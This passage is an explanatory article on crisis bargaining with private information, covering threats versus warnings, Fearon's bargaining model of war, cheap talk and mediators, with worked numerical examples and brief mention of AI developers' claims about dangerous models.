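# Crisis bargaining with private information: when can a threat claim be believed or checked?

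## What is a threat claim, and who knows what?

Crisis bargaining is negotiation in which failure to agree brings a breakdown that both sides would rather avoid, such as a war or a long strike. Game theorists, economists and scholars of international relations study it mainly to explain why the breakdown sometimes happens anyway. Much of their explanation relies on private information, meaning facts relevant to the bargain that only one side knows. The political scientist James Fearon built the best-known model of how such information can lead states to war.

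A party makes a threat claim when it says that it knows of a severe danger the other party cannot see, and asks for something on that basis. This happens well beyond diplomacy. An intelligence service might tell its government that a neighbour is preparing an attack and ask for a larger budget. A company that builds AI systems might tell a regulator that its newest model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and ask for public help in guarding it. The claimant is the party that makes the claim, the responder is the party that must decide whether to give something up because of it, and the concession is whatever the responder gives because it believes, or half believes, the claim. The claim may well be true, but it is hard for the responder to judge because a claimant with nothing to report could use exactly the same words.

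### Whose act is the danger?

A threat is a claim about what the speaker will do, while a warning is a claim about what someone or something else will do. "Pay me or I will burn down your shop" is a threat, and "your wiring will burn down your shop" is a warning. To judge the threat, the shopkeeper has to assess the speaker's intentions, whereas the warning requires her to assess the wiring and whether the speaker has looked at it and reported honestly.

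In ordinary English, people also use "threat" for an announcement of coming harm with no demand attached, as Anderson (2023) points out in *Notes to Coercion*. Only conditional threats matter for bargaining, because only they offer the hearer a way to avoid the harm.

The economist Schelling (1980), in *A Reorientation of Game Theory*, distinguished threats from warnings differently. In his sense, a person who threatens says that he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do if the moment came. He suggested the word "warning" for an announcement of something the speaker would have good reason to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him in this sense, but if she says she will shoot him, she is threatening. By the definitions above, both statements are threats because the householder decides whether to act in both cases. Schelling's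 distinction explains why some threats are easier to believe than others. He also noted that true information is difficult to convey credibly in both threats and warnings. Someone who has already bound himself to carry out a threat must still get the evidence of that across, much as a person who has seen a fire must convince others of it.

American labour law shows how hard it can be to tell threats from warnings. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when an employer may tell workers that a union would be bad for the company. It allowed predictions, based on objective fact, about "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". If the employer implies that he may act on his own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity and "known only to him", the statement becomes a threat of retaliation. Sinclair, one of the employers in the case,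 had told its workers that its finances were precarious, that the union would probably strike, and that a strike would probably close the plant and leave them struggling to find other work. Read step by step, this is a warning about economic forces, but the Court upheld the labour board's finding that it was a threat. The union had not yet made any demands, so Sinclair had no support for assuming it would strike, and the company admitted that it had no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

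Later that year, in *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co* (1969), the First Circuit read *Gissel* as identifying two separate faults. An employer may signal that it will deliberately inflict harm, or it may say without objective evidence that harm from outside causes is likely. Such an unfounded warning can mislead workers even when the employer has no plan to retaliate.

The difference between a warning and a threat may lie only in the speaker's preferences and motives. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article of the same name, describes four employers who tell their workers, in the same words, that they will close if the union wins. The first would rather stay open but commits itself to closing in order to frighten the voters. The second is indifferent between closing and staying open, and makes the announcement for the same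 purpose. Both are threatening. The third would prefer to close and says so only to inform, which is a warning in Nozick's sense. The fourth would also prefer to close but hopes the news will sway the vote, and its case is disputed.

Claims about what the claimant's own product can do mix the two kinds more thoroughly. AI developers, who run private tests on their own systems, make such claims. A developer that says its model can break into computer networks is describing a fact about the model, as in a warning, and a test could confirm it. But the developer also decides whether to release the model and how well to guard it, so the size of the danger depends partly on the developer's future conduct, as with a threat.

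The sociologist Tilly (1985) described a similar mixture in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, where he compared governments to protection rackets. He argued that people judge a protector mainly by whether the danger is real and whether it comes from outside. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges for protection from it, while a legitimate protector provides needed protection from a danger it has little control over. Tilly thought many governments were closer to racketeers than their defenders admit, since they often provoke or invent the foreign threats they charge their citizens to keep away. His test is useful for assessing developers' claims that their own products are dangerous, but it does not settle them, because a developer may be sincerely alarmed by something it made and also gain from saying so.

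Product claims are also hard to classify because the definitions of a threat and an offer both depend on a baseline, meaning how things would otherwise go. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Suppose a company proposes to contain a dangerous product in return for a subsidy. This is an offer if the baseline is a world where the product already exists and is uncontained, but it looks much more like a threat if the baseline is a world where the company never made the product or contained it at its own expense.

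### What the responder can check

A claim is verifiable if someone other than the claimant can establish whether it is true before the responder has to decide. Waiting a month would show whether a forecast of an invasion next month was correct, but that does not make the forecast verifiable for a government that must decide this week whether to mobilise.

A claimant can prove some claims outright. In the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) gives the example of Israeli aircraft dropping paint bombs on Egypt's Aswan Dam during the Yom Kippur War. An air force that could not destroy the dam could not have done this, so the act left no doubt that Israel could. Slantchev adds that such demonstrations are rare because a state that reveals a capability without using it gives its opponent time to prepare a defence.

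More often the claimant can prove only part of the claim. Sinclair could have opened its accounts to show that its finances were weak, and it could have looked into why other plants nearby had closed. But no document could have shown what the union, which had not yet made a demand, would do after winning. The Court quoted with approval a lower court's remark that a plant closing is very unlikely to be "capable of proof" in advance. Partial proof can also mislead, because a claimant can prove the true steps in an argument and so make the weak step seem more credible. Test results are similarly limited, since they record what a product did under test conditions and are weaker evidence of what strangers would manage to do with it.

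There are other claims that nobody can check in time, and claims about intentions are the standard case. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that saying one would fight does not make it true, and that when it is true, saying so does not always make others believe it. He noted that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came. In the second case, even complete access to the claimant's thinking at the time of the threat would have misled the responder. Some warnings are no easier to check. Tilly's example is the preacher of hellfire, who collects from his parishioners only to the extent that they believe his predictions.

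Threats and warnings both vary in how far the responder can check them. A state threatening a missile strike can prove that it has the missiles but may be unable to prove that it would launch them. A warning may concern a crack in a bridge that any engineer could inspect, or it may rest on the word of one informant whom the claimant will not name.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

The standard way to reason about such situations goes back to 1967, when the economist Harsanyi developed a theory of games whose players are unsure of important facts, such as one another's payoffs or how much the others know (*Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*). Each player assigns a probability to every possibility and acts on those probabilities.

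A type is one of the possible kinds of claimant that the responder cannot tell apart. In Slantchev's model of a military crisis, the challenger is either "tough" and will fight if the defender resists, or "weak" and will back down. Only the challenger knows which it is, so its type is its private information.

A belief is the probability that the responder gives to each type. In Slantchev's game, the defender loses 10 by giving in, loses 15 by resisting a tough challenger and gains 10 by resisting a weak one. The defender therefore does better to resist if it believes the probability that the challenger is tough is below 0.8, and to give in if it believes the probability is above 0.8.

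Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a belief after hearing a message. For a warning about a danger that is either severe or mild, it reads:

P(severe, given a warning) = P(severe) × P(warning if severe) ÷ P(warning)

The last term is the total chance of hearing a warning, across both severe and mild danger. If claimants would warn equally often in both cases, hearing a warning does not change the belief.

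An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each type of claimant and one for the responder, such that nobody could gain by changing only their own. The responder's beliefs must also follow, by Bayes' rule, from what each type does. Slantchev's crisis shows why this requirement matters. A tough challenger wants the defender to know it is tough, because the defender would then give in and both would avoid a war. But if the defender believed every declaration of toughness, weak challengers would declare themselves tough too, and the defender would have no reason to believe the declaration.

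### A worked example

In a simple example, a danger is severe with probability 0.2 and otherwise mild. If the responder does nothing, it loses 100 if the danger is severe and nothing if it is mild. If the responder concedes, it loses 30 and the danger is removed. The claimant gains 30 from the concession in either case. The claimant knows whether the danger is severe, but the responder knows only the probabilities.

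| | Danger severe (probability 0.2) | Danger mild (probability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Responder concedes | Responder loses 30, claimant gains 30 | Responder loses 30, claimant gains 30 |
| Responder does nothing | Responder loses 100, claimant gains 0 | Responder loses 0, claimant gains 0 |

The responder believes the danger is severe with probability *q*. It loses 100*q* on average if it does nothing and 30 for certain if it concedes, so conceding is better only when *q* is greater than 0.3. At the starting belief of 0.2, doing nothing loses only 20 on average, so the responder does not concede. A claim has to raise *q* above 0.3 to change that decision.

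Suppose that claimants always warn when the danger is severe, which has probability 0.2, and also warn in half of the mild cases. The chance of a warning is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so by Bayes' rule the responder's belief that the danger is severe after a warning is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33, and it concedes. But these strategies are not an equilibrium. If a claimant wins 30 with a warning and loses nothing by sending one, it has no reason to hold back in half of the mild cases. Once claimants warn in every case, the belief falls back to 0.2 and the responder keeps its 30.

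Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the same threshold rule to weather forecasts. They advise a forecast user whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent to act whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 0.1. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the severe danger in the example caused a loss of 200 instead of 100, the threshold would drop to 0.15 and the responder would concede without hearing any claim. A claimant who wants the concession can therefore gain by exaggerating how bad the danger is, even if everyone agrees on how likely it is. The weather forecaster, unlike the claimant who earns 30 from a concession, earns nothing in this simple model when a farmer covers his crops.

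The responder can mistakenly concede to a false claim, which wastes 30, or ignore a true one and lose 100 when conceding would have taken only 30, an avoidable loss of 70. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, calculates the expense of a forecasting system in a similar way, counting the cost of precautions for every false alarm and the full loss for every miss. With perfect forecasts, the average expense is the cost of precautions multiplied by how often the event occurs. In the example, this is 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with 20 for a responder who never concedes and 30 for one who always does. Reliable knowledge of the danger would therefore save the responder 14 on average compared with never conceding, the better of those two policies. An honest claimant would also gain, since it would receive its 30 whenever the danger was severe.

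When the same parties meet repeatedly, false alarms can lead some people to ignore the next true warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the forecasters' model so that the share of people who heed a warning depends on how many past warnings were false. They found that forecasters can then do more good by waiting for a higher probability than the simple ratio of cost to loss would require. False alarms therefore make even a warner with nothing to gain less effective.

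## Why does private information make bargaining break down?

In the worked example above, a responder who ignored a true warning lost more than it needed to. When the claim is a threat of war, ignoring a true one can lead to war, which leaves both sides worse off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever let this happen. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory it produces. Scholars had offered many reasons why a government might expect to gain from a war, but Fearon objected that these reasons do not explain why two governments fail to find a settlement that both would prefer.

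### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cost A 15 and B 5. On average, A would come out of the war with 60 − 15 = 45 and B with 40 − 5 = 35. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gives A more than 45 and less than 65. These settlements make up the bargaining range.

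More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A win with probability *p*, and let war cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. The range of settlements that both prefer to war has width *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything.

This result assumes that the two sides do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon thought that indivisible issues were rare, because states can add money or other concessions to even out a settlement, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But he accepted that some compromises are politically unthinkable. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody considered having the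 candidates take turns.

### A gamble over B's costs

Fearon's main answer to the puzzle is that governments have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. A small change to the example shows how this can lead to war. War now costs B either 5 or 25, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

A low-cost B expects 35 from war and a high-cost B expects 15. If A demands 65, both types accept, assuming that B accepts whenever it would do no better by fighting. If A demands 85, only the high-cost type accepts. A can always do at least as well with one of these two demands as with any other.

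| | B's war cost is 5 | B's war cost is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 65 | B accepts: A gets 65, B gets 35 | B accepts: A gets 65, B gets 35 |
| A demands 85 | War: A gets 45, B gets 35 | B accepts: A gets 85, B gets 15 |

Let *r* be the probability A assigns to B's cost being high. Demanding 85 earns A an average of 85*r* + 45(1 − *r*), or 45 + 40*r*. This is more than the safe 65 when *r* is above one half. If *r* is 0.6, the larger demand earns A 69 on average, so A makes it, and war follows 40% of the time.

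Both types of B would have accepted a demand for 65, so A could have avoided the war. By gambling, A gains 4 on average, while B loses 12 on average because a high-cost B now keeps 15 instead of 35. The difference of 8 is the average waste from war, since the two sides together lose 20 when they fight.

In this example A runs either a 40% risk of war or none. In Fearon's model, B's cost can take any value in a range, so A can demand slightly more by accepting a slightly larger risk. For example, if B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40, A's best demand is 72.5. War then follows if B's cost is below 12.5, which happens about 31% of the time. A would avoid all risk only if its own cost of war were 40 or more. Fearon proved for a broad class of cases that there is always some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough.

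A and B agree throughout that A would win with probability 0.6. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon's model shows that wars can also begin without that disagreement, if one side misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

### Why B cannot simply say that its costs are low

A low-cost B cannot prevent the war by telling A about its costs before A makes a demand. In this case B is the claimant, A is the responder, and the concession is a demand of 65 instead of 85. The claim fails for the same reason as a declaration of toughness in Slantchev's crisis. A high-cost B would make it too, because it would keep 35 instead of 15 if A believed it, whereas a low-cost B gets 35 from either the settlement or the war. A therefore still puts the probability of high costs at 0.6 and demands 85.

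A also loses from being unable to believe B. When B's costs really are low, A gets 45 from a war instead of 65 from a settlement. If A could find out B's cost before making its demand, it would earn 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 65 = 77 on average, which is 8 more than it gets by gambling, so it would pay up to 8 for a reliable check.

Fearon proved a general version of this result. If B loses nothing by making an announcement, and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says. The risk of war is then the same as if B had said nothing. Such announcements can matter in some other kinds of bargaining, and B can make its words more believable by accepting some loss to back them up, for example by mobilising troops. However, Fearon warned that such acts may themselves raise the risk of war.

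He illustrated the problem with the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight.

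Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more strongly. By then Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

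Private information about strength can also make bargaining break down. If two states disputed a prize worth 100, each was certain of winning, and war would cost each of them 20, each would expect 80 from fighting, and no division of the prize could give both that much. Fearon followed Harsanyi in arguing that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. By this argument, if two rational governments disagree, one must know something the other does not, which raises the question of why they do not share what they know.

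The 1904 war between Russia and Japan suggests that bargaining can break down when a state can't prove its strength without risking its advantage. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own relatively untested army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about its army's quality. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but this might have ruined the plan.

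### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

In the examples so far, A makes one demand that B can accept or reject. Real crises have no fixed rules, so it matters whether the conclusions depend on this procedure. In 1990 the political scientist Jeffrey Banks studied every possible procedure for cases in which only one side has private information. According to the summary in Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2010), he found that types that would do better in a war get better settlements but also run a greater risk of war.

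These two findings are connected, because weak types would imitate strong ones if they could get a better settlement at no extra risk. Suppose a procedure gives B 25 if it acts like a high-cost type and 45 if it acts like a low-cost type, unless war breaks out. A high-cost B, which gets only 15 from war, will imitate a low-cost B unless that makes war likely enough. If imitation leads to war with probability *w*, a high-cost B expects 15*w* + 45(1 − *w*), which is more than 25 until *w* reaches two thirds. A low-cost B will accept a two-thirds risk of war, because it gets 35 from fighting and still averages about 38, more than the 25 it would get by acting like a high-cost type.

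The pattern does not always hold when states have options between war and peace. In *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, Kenkel and Schram added measures such as sanctions, airstrikes and cyberattacks to the standard models. They found conditions under which a state that is privately more willing to fight faces a lower risk of war or expects less from a settlement.

Fey and Ramsay extended Banks's approach to crises in which both sides have private information. They assumed that agreements are voluntary, so either side can always fight if it expects to do better by fighting than by accepting a proposed settlement.

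A result from economics called the revelation principle makes it possible to cover every bargaining procedure at once. Any procedure, however complicated, can be replaced with a referee who asks each country for its type, works out how those types would have bargained in equilibrium, and announces the result. A country that lied to the referee would get what it could have got by copying another type's strategy in the original bargaining. Since no type gains from such copying in equilibrium, no country gains from lying to the referee. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which countries report truthfully to a referee. If no arrangement of this kind can always avoid war, then no bargaining procedure can.

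When countries are uncertain only about each other's costs, some procedures avoid war completely. An arbitrator could propose a division that matches the odds of winning, which both sides know. In the example, this would give A 60 and B 40, and both sides would prefer it to war whatever B's costs were. But Fey and Ramsay also proved that a procedure that always avoids war must give a country the same payoff on average, whatever its costs. Under the arbitrator's proposal, B gets 40 whether its costs are low or high. A procedure that rewards a country for being more willing to fight must therefore carry some risk of war.

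This result helped settle a disagreement about how far theorists could trust the earlier models. Leventoğlu and Tarar had shown in 2008 that small changes in the timing of offers could produce equilibria without war, even with uncertainty about costs, which seemed to weaken the link between private information and war. Fey and Ramsay pointed out that both types of the informed country receive the same payoff in that model's peaceful equilibrium, as their theorem requires.

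The parties may not choose a peaceful procedure even when one exists. A expects 69 from making its own demand and would get only 60 from the arbitrator, so it has no reason to use arbitration. In *Bargaining power in crisis bargaining*, Leventoğlu (2023) studied a model in which one side designs the terms of the bargain and found that the likelihood of war depends on what kind of information is private and which side has it.

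Uncertainty about strength is a harder problem than uncertainty about costs. Suppose both sides know that war would cost A 15 and B 5, but only B knows whether A's chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.9. A thinks the two are equally likely, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and expects 60 − 15 = 45 from war. If A's chance is really 0.3, B is strong and expects 70 − 5 = 65 from war. A procedure that always avoided war would have to give both types of B the same amount, which would have to be at least 65. That would leave A with at most 35, so A would rather fight. Each case has a bargaining range, but no single settlement lies in both ranges.

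Peace would be possible in this example if the two sides' costs of war added up to at least 30, which is the gap between A's average chance of winning and its chance against a strong B. Fey and Ramsay derived the general form of this threshold. Every voluntary procedure carries some risk of war if total costs are below the threshold, but at least one avoids war if they reach it. An outsider can also make up the shortfall with money. The costs in the example add up to 20, so a subsidy of 10 would be enough to pay a strong B 65 and A 45.

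Costs and strength have different effects because B's cost changes only what B gets from a war, while B's strength also changes what A gets. Fey and Ramsay illustrated uncertainty about costs with Britain in the 1930s, which had a fairly good picture of German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. They illustrated uncertainty about strength with Egypt and Syria in 1973, which had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

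Uncertainty about a warning resembles uncertainty about strength, because the claimant has private information about the danger and therefore about how much the responder will lose by refusing to act.

A mediator may not help. In *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), Fey and Ramsay studied mediators who carry messages between the sides and rely on what each side tells them. They found that the sides could reach the same outcomes by talking directly, because they have just as much incentive to lie to the mediator as to each other. But Hörner and colleagues found that a mediator who communicates cleverly with both sides can sometimes achieve as much as an arbitrator, according to the literature review in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021).

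### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Researchers cannot easily observe what governments privately knew before a war, but in a laboratory they can control what each person knows. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, had pairs of people bargain over how to divide a sum of money. One player knew the sum, and the other knew only how likely each possible sum was. A failure to agree counted as a strike, because the situation resembles bargaining between a union and a firm when only the firm knows its profits.

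Such a firm is tempted to plead poverty. To see when a strike might be worthwhile, suppose the sum is either 10 or 2, with equal probability. A union that asks for 2 will always get it, but if it holds out for nearly 10, it will strike half the time and still get nearly 5 on average. If the sum is instead either 10 or 6, the union does better to ask for 6, and a strike only wastes money.

Forsythe and colleagues compared games in which strikes could be efficient with games in which they could not. A strike is efficient in this sense if the players could not avoid it without making one of them worse off, given that the informed player will lie whenever lying is to their advantage. The researchers found this distinction very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. The theory assumes that players are sure of each other's aims, but the subjects could not be, because they differed a good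 deal in generosity and willingness to take risks. Forsythe and colleagues nevertheless judged that their main conclusions held up.

People also fail to agree when nobody has private information. Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, had subjects bargain repeatedly, with full information on both sides, over a sum that shrank as they delayed. Strikes were frequent and did not disappear with experience. A strike in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that private information caused it. Forsythe and colleagues offer more convincing evidence because they varied the conditions that the theory treats as important, and strikes followed the predicted pattern.

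*Learning from Strike* reports on take-it-or-leave-it games in which the person making the offer was uncertain about the situation. Strikes became less common when bargainers could see how earlier negotiations had ended, since they adjusted their claims in response. But because subjects also cared about fairness, this information was not enough to guarantee an outcome that was better for everyone.

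### Commitment problems

Fearon's second explanation for war, which he called a commitment problem, does not depend on private information. Two sides may agree about everything, including which settlements they would both prefer to war, and still fight because one of them cannot promise to keep to a settlement later.

One version arises when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.5 if B did, and that war still costs A 15 and B 5. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 75 − 15 = 60, and B only if it gets at least 50 − 5 = 45. Together they need 105 out of a prize of 100, so at least one will always be tempted to attack. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thought they more likely narrow the range of workable settlements and so make other problems harder to solve.

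A shift in power over time can have a similar effect. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period and both sides value each period at 0.9 times the one before, which makes the whole stream worth 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.3, but from the next period onwards that probability will be 0.8. Fighting lowers B's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A will then demand as much as B will tolerate, leaving B with a future worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Even if A gave B the entire prize for the current period, B would have only 1.9. A would like to promise to be generous later, but nobody can enforce that promise, so B attacks.

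Fearon saw an element of this in the crisis of 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would allow it to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. He did not think this fear alone caused the war, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear probably made Germany more willing to take risks in a crisis that private information had already made dangerous.

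Territory can create a commitment problem too, if it makes its new owner stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more. Proof that he needed them for defence would not have removed this fear, because the Finns were worried about what he would do once he had them. A reliable check on a claim can prevent a breakdown caused by private information, but it cannot make a promise enforceable.

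### Is private information a good explanation?

One objection is that states always have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, so these cannot explain why some disputes end in war and most do not. Fearon accepted this, but replied that theorists first have to work out how private information can cause a war at all, and can then use specific models to find the conditions under which it does. In the ultimatum example, B has private information whatever A believes, but A risks war only when it puts the chance that B has a high cost of war above one half. If A's cost of war rose from 15 to 40, its war payoff would fall from 45 to 20, and it would risk war only if that chance were above about 0.69.

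Rational players can also fight when neither has private information. Fearon's commitment problems can cause this, and Fey and Ramsay cite a bargaining model by Slantchev in which it happens. They present their own results as covering one important class of conflicts and do not claim that private information causes all wars.

Fearon also questioned how often private information about military strength is important. If it often were, a government that saw its opponent stand firm should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than it had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although governments very often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that disagreements between governments about who would win may more often come from the difficulty of judging a complicated situation than from secret knowledge on either side.

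## When does a warning that cannot be checked win a concession?

In Fearon's model, B gains nothing by announcing that its costs of war are low, because a B with high costs would announce the same thing. A similar problem arises in the first worked example, where the responder loses 30 by conceding and would lose 100 from a severe danger. If every claimant warns, the responder's belief that the danger is severe stays at 0.2, below the 0.3 it needs to concede, so it refuses.

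Such a warning is cheap talk, meaning a message that nobody can check and that does not itself change anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. If the listener chooses between two actions and the sender always wants the same one, every equilibrium is of this kind. But people do act on warnings they can't check, and this can be reasonable if some senders are more honest than others or if senders care about more than getting the largest possible concession.

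### Some claimants are honest

Suppose some claimants warn only when the danger is severe, even though a false warning would earn them 30. Let *h* be the probability that the claimant is honest in this sense. The others are opportunists, who always warn. By Bayes' rule:

P(severe, given a warning) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *h*))

The second term in the denominator is the chance that the danger is mild and the claimant is an opportunist. As *h* rises, false warnings become rarer, so the responder has more reason to believe a warning.

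| Probability that the claimant is honest | Belief that the danger is severe after a warning | Responder's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Refuses |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Concedes |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | Concedes |
| 1 | 1.00 | Concedes |

The belief passes 0.3 when *h* exceeds about 0.42. If *h* is 0.5, two warnings in three are false, but the responder still does better to concede, because it loses 30 by conceding and 33 on average by ignoring a warning. This is the basic way an unverifiable claim wins a concession.

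The responder gains little by heeding every warning. It hears a warning 60% of the time, so it loses 18 on average. It would lose 20 if it never conceded, and 6 if it could tell true warnings from false ones. Of the 18, 12 goes to claimants whose warnings are false. An opportunist receives 30 every time, while an honest claimant averages 6 because it receives 30 only when the danger is severe.

Opportunists therefore depend on honest claimants to win concessions. But if easy concessions attract enough new opportunists to push *h* below 0.42, the responder stops conceding to anyone. An honest claimant facing a severe danger then gets nothing, and the responder loses 100.

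The responder needs more trust to concede when severe danger is rarer. If the danger were severe with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2, the responder would concede only if *h* were above about 0.88. Opportunists would still warn in most mild cases, and with fewer severe cases, a smaller share of warnings would be true.

It is reasonable to assume that some claimants are honest. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites experiments suggesting that people have some aversion to lying itself. Claimants may also stay honest because they will need the responder to believe them again, or back their words with a costly act, but the calculation above requires neither.

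### The two sides partly agree

A claimant may also tell the truth because a lie would get it something it doesn't want. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives the example of an airline that hires both pilots and stewards and pays the pilots more. An applicant who has never flown a plane would like the higher salary, but has a good reason not to claim thousands of hours in the cockpit. The airline can learn something from what the applicant says because neither wants a crash.

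Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when two sides' interests overlap only partly, the informed side in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. In a standard version of their model, the severity of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The responder wants its concession to match the severity, such as conceding 0.4 to a danger of 0.4. The claimant wants a slightly larger concession, and the difference is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual concession and the one it wanted.

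Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the responder believed exact figures, a claimant who had seen a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5 and get what it wanted. The responder would realise this, so exact reports cannot be believable in equilibrium.

Two vague messages can still work. Call them "minor" and "serious", and let *x* be the severity at which the claimant switches from one to the other. On hearing "minor", the responder concedes the average of the range from 0 to *x*, which is *x*/2. On hearing "serious", it concedes (1 + *x*)/2. A claimant who has seen exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred concession of *x* + 0.1 has to lie halfway between the two responses:

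*x* + 0.1 = *x*/2 + 0.25

This gives *x* = 0.3. The responder concedes 0.15 after "minor" and 0.65 after "serious". A claimant who has seen a danger of 0.2 would like a concession of 0.3. It could get 0.65 by exaggerating, but 0.15 is closer to what it wants, so it admits that the danger is minor.

The same reasoning shows that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so alarming messages are vaguer than reassuring ones. With a bias of 0.1, "minor" covers the lowest 0.3 of the severity scale and "serious" covers the remaining 0.7. Three ranges would not fit, since the second and third would need widths of more than 0.4 and 0.8. Up to seven messages are possible if the bias is 0.01, but none are informative if it is 0.25 or more.

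Even two messages reduce the responder's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. The claimant gains by the same amount, so before learning how severe the danger is, it too would prefer its messages to carry information. Nobody gains from the claimant's bias in this model, because a responder that understands the bias allows for it.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the result still holds. It is harder to explain why the two sides would settle on the informative equilibrium when babbling is also possible. Wolitzky describes one answer, which adds a small chance that the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. If higher messages also go with higher severity and larger responses, only the equilibrium with the most messages survives in the example above, so even strategic senders convey information.

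In *Has the Cyber Warfare Threat been Overstated?*, Ma and Chen applied the model to a lobbyist who advises a government about cyberattacks. They concluded that the two can agree on a view of the threat, but the lobbyist's bias makes it hard to avoid losing some information. This conclusion follows from the model, so it is not evidence that anyone has exaggerated a particular threat.

The model also assumes that the responder knows how biased the claimant is and discounts its words accordingly. Ottaviani and Squintani (2015), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, allowed for listeners who take messages at face value, and found an equilibrium in which senders exaggerate and deceive them. An expert audience may therefore correctly take "catastrophic" to mean "fairly bad", while newcomers may concede too much.

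A claimant that always wants the largest possible concession can sometimes still convey which of two dangers is worse. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better. Naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a security agency that would use any excuse for a larger budget might be believable when it ranks two threats, if it gets the same amount whichever it ranks higher.

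Barton (2025), in *Robust Communication*, found that this kind of honesty can break down once the sender has even slight private preferences. If the agency secretly prefers working on one of the threats, its ranking may reflect that preference instead of the evidence. Communication may become robust again if the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts.

A responder may also be able to get the truth from two informed claimants by comparing their reports. In another of Wolitzky's examples, the responder has some action that both claimants like less than any other reasonable one, and takes it whenever their reports disagree. Both then report truthfully, because a claimant that lies alone triggers that action. Wolitzky cautions that such an action may not exist in practice. The method also fails if the claimants agree to tell the same lie.

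### Mediators who only want peace

A neutral party that cares only about preventing a disaster has a reason to warn of it whatever the evidence, so a responder may have no more reason to trust its warning than an interested party's.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) makes this argument about mediators who advise one side to concede because the other will otherwise fight. One of its examples is the Falklands dispute between Argentina and Britain. Kydd reasoned that Argentina would presumably not have started the crisis if it had known that Britain would fight to take back the islands. A mediator who could have convinced Argentina of this might have prevented a war.

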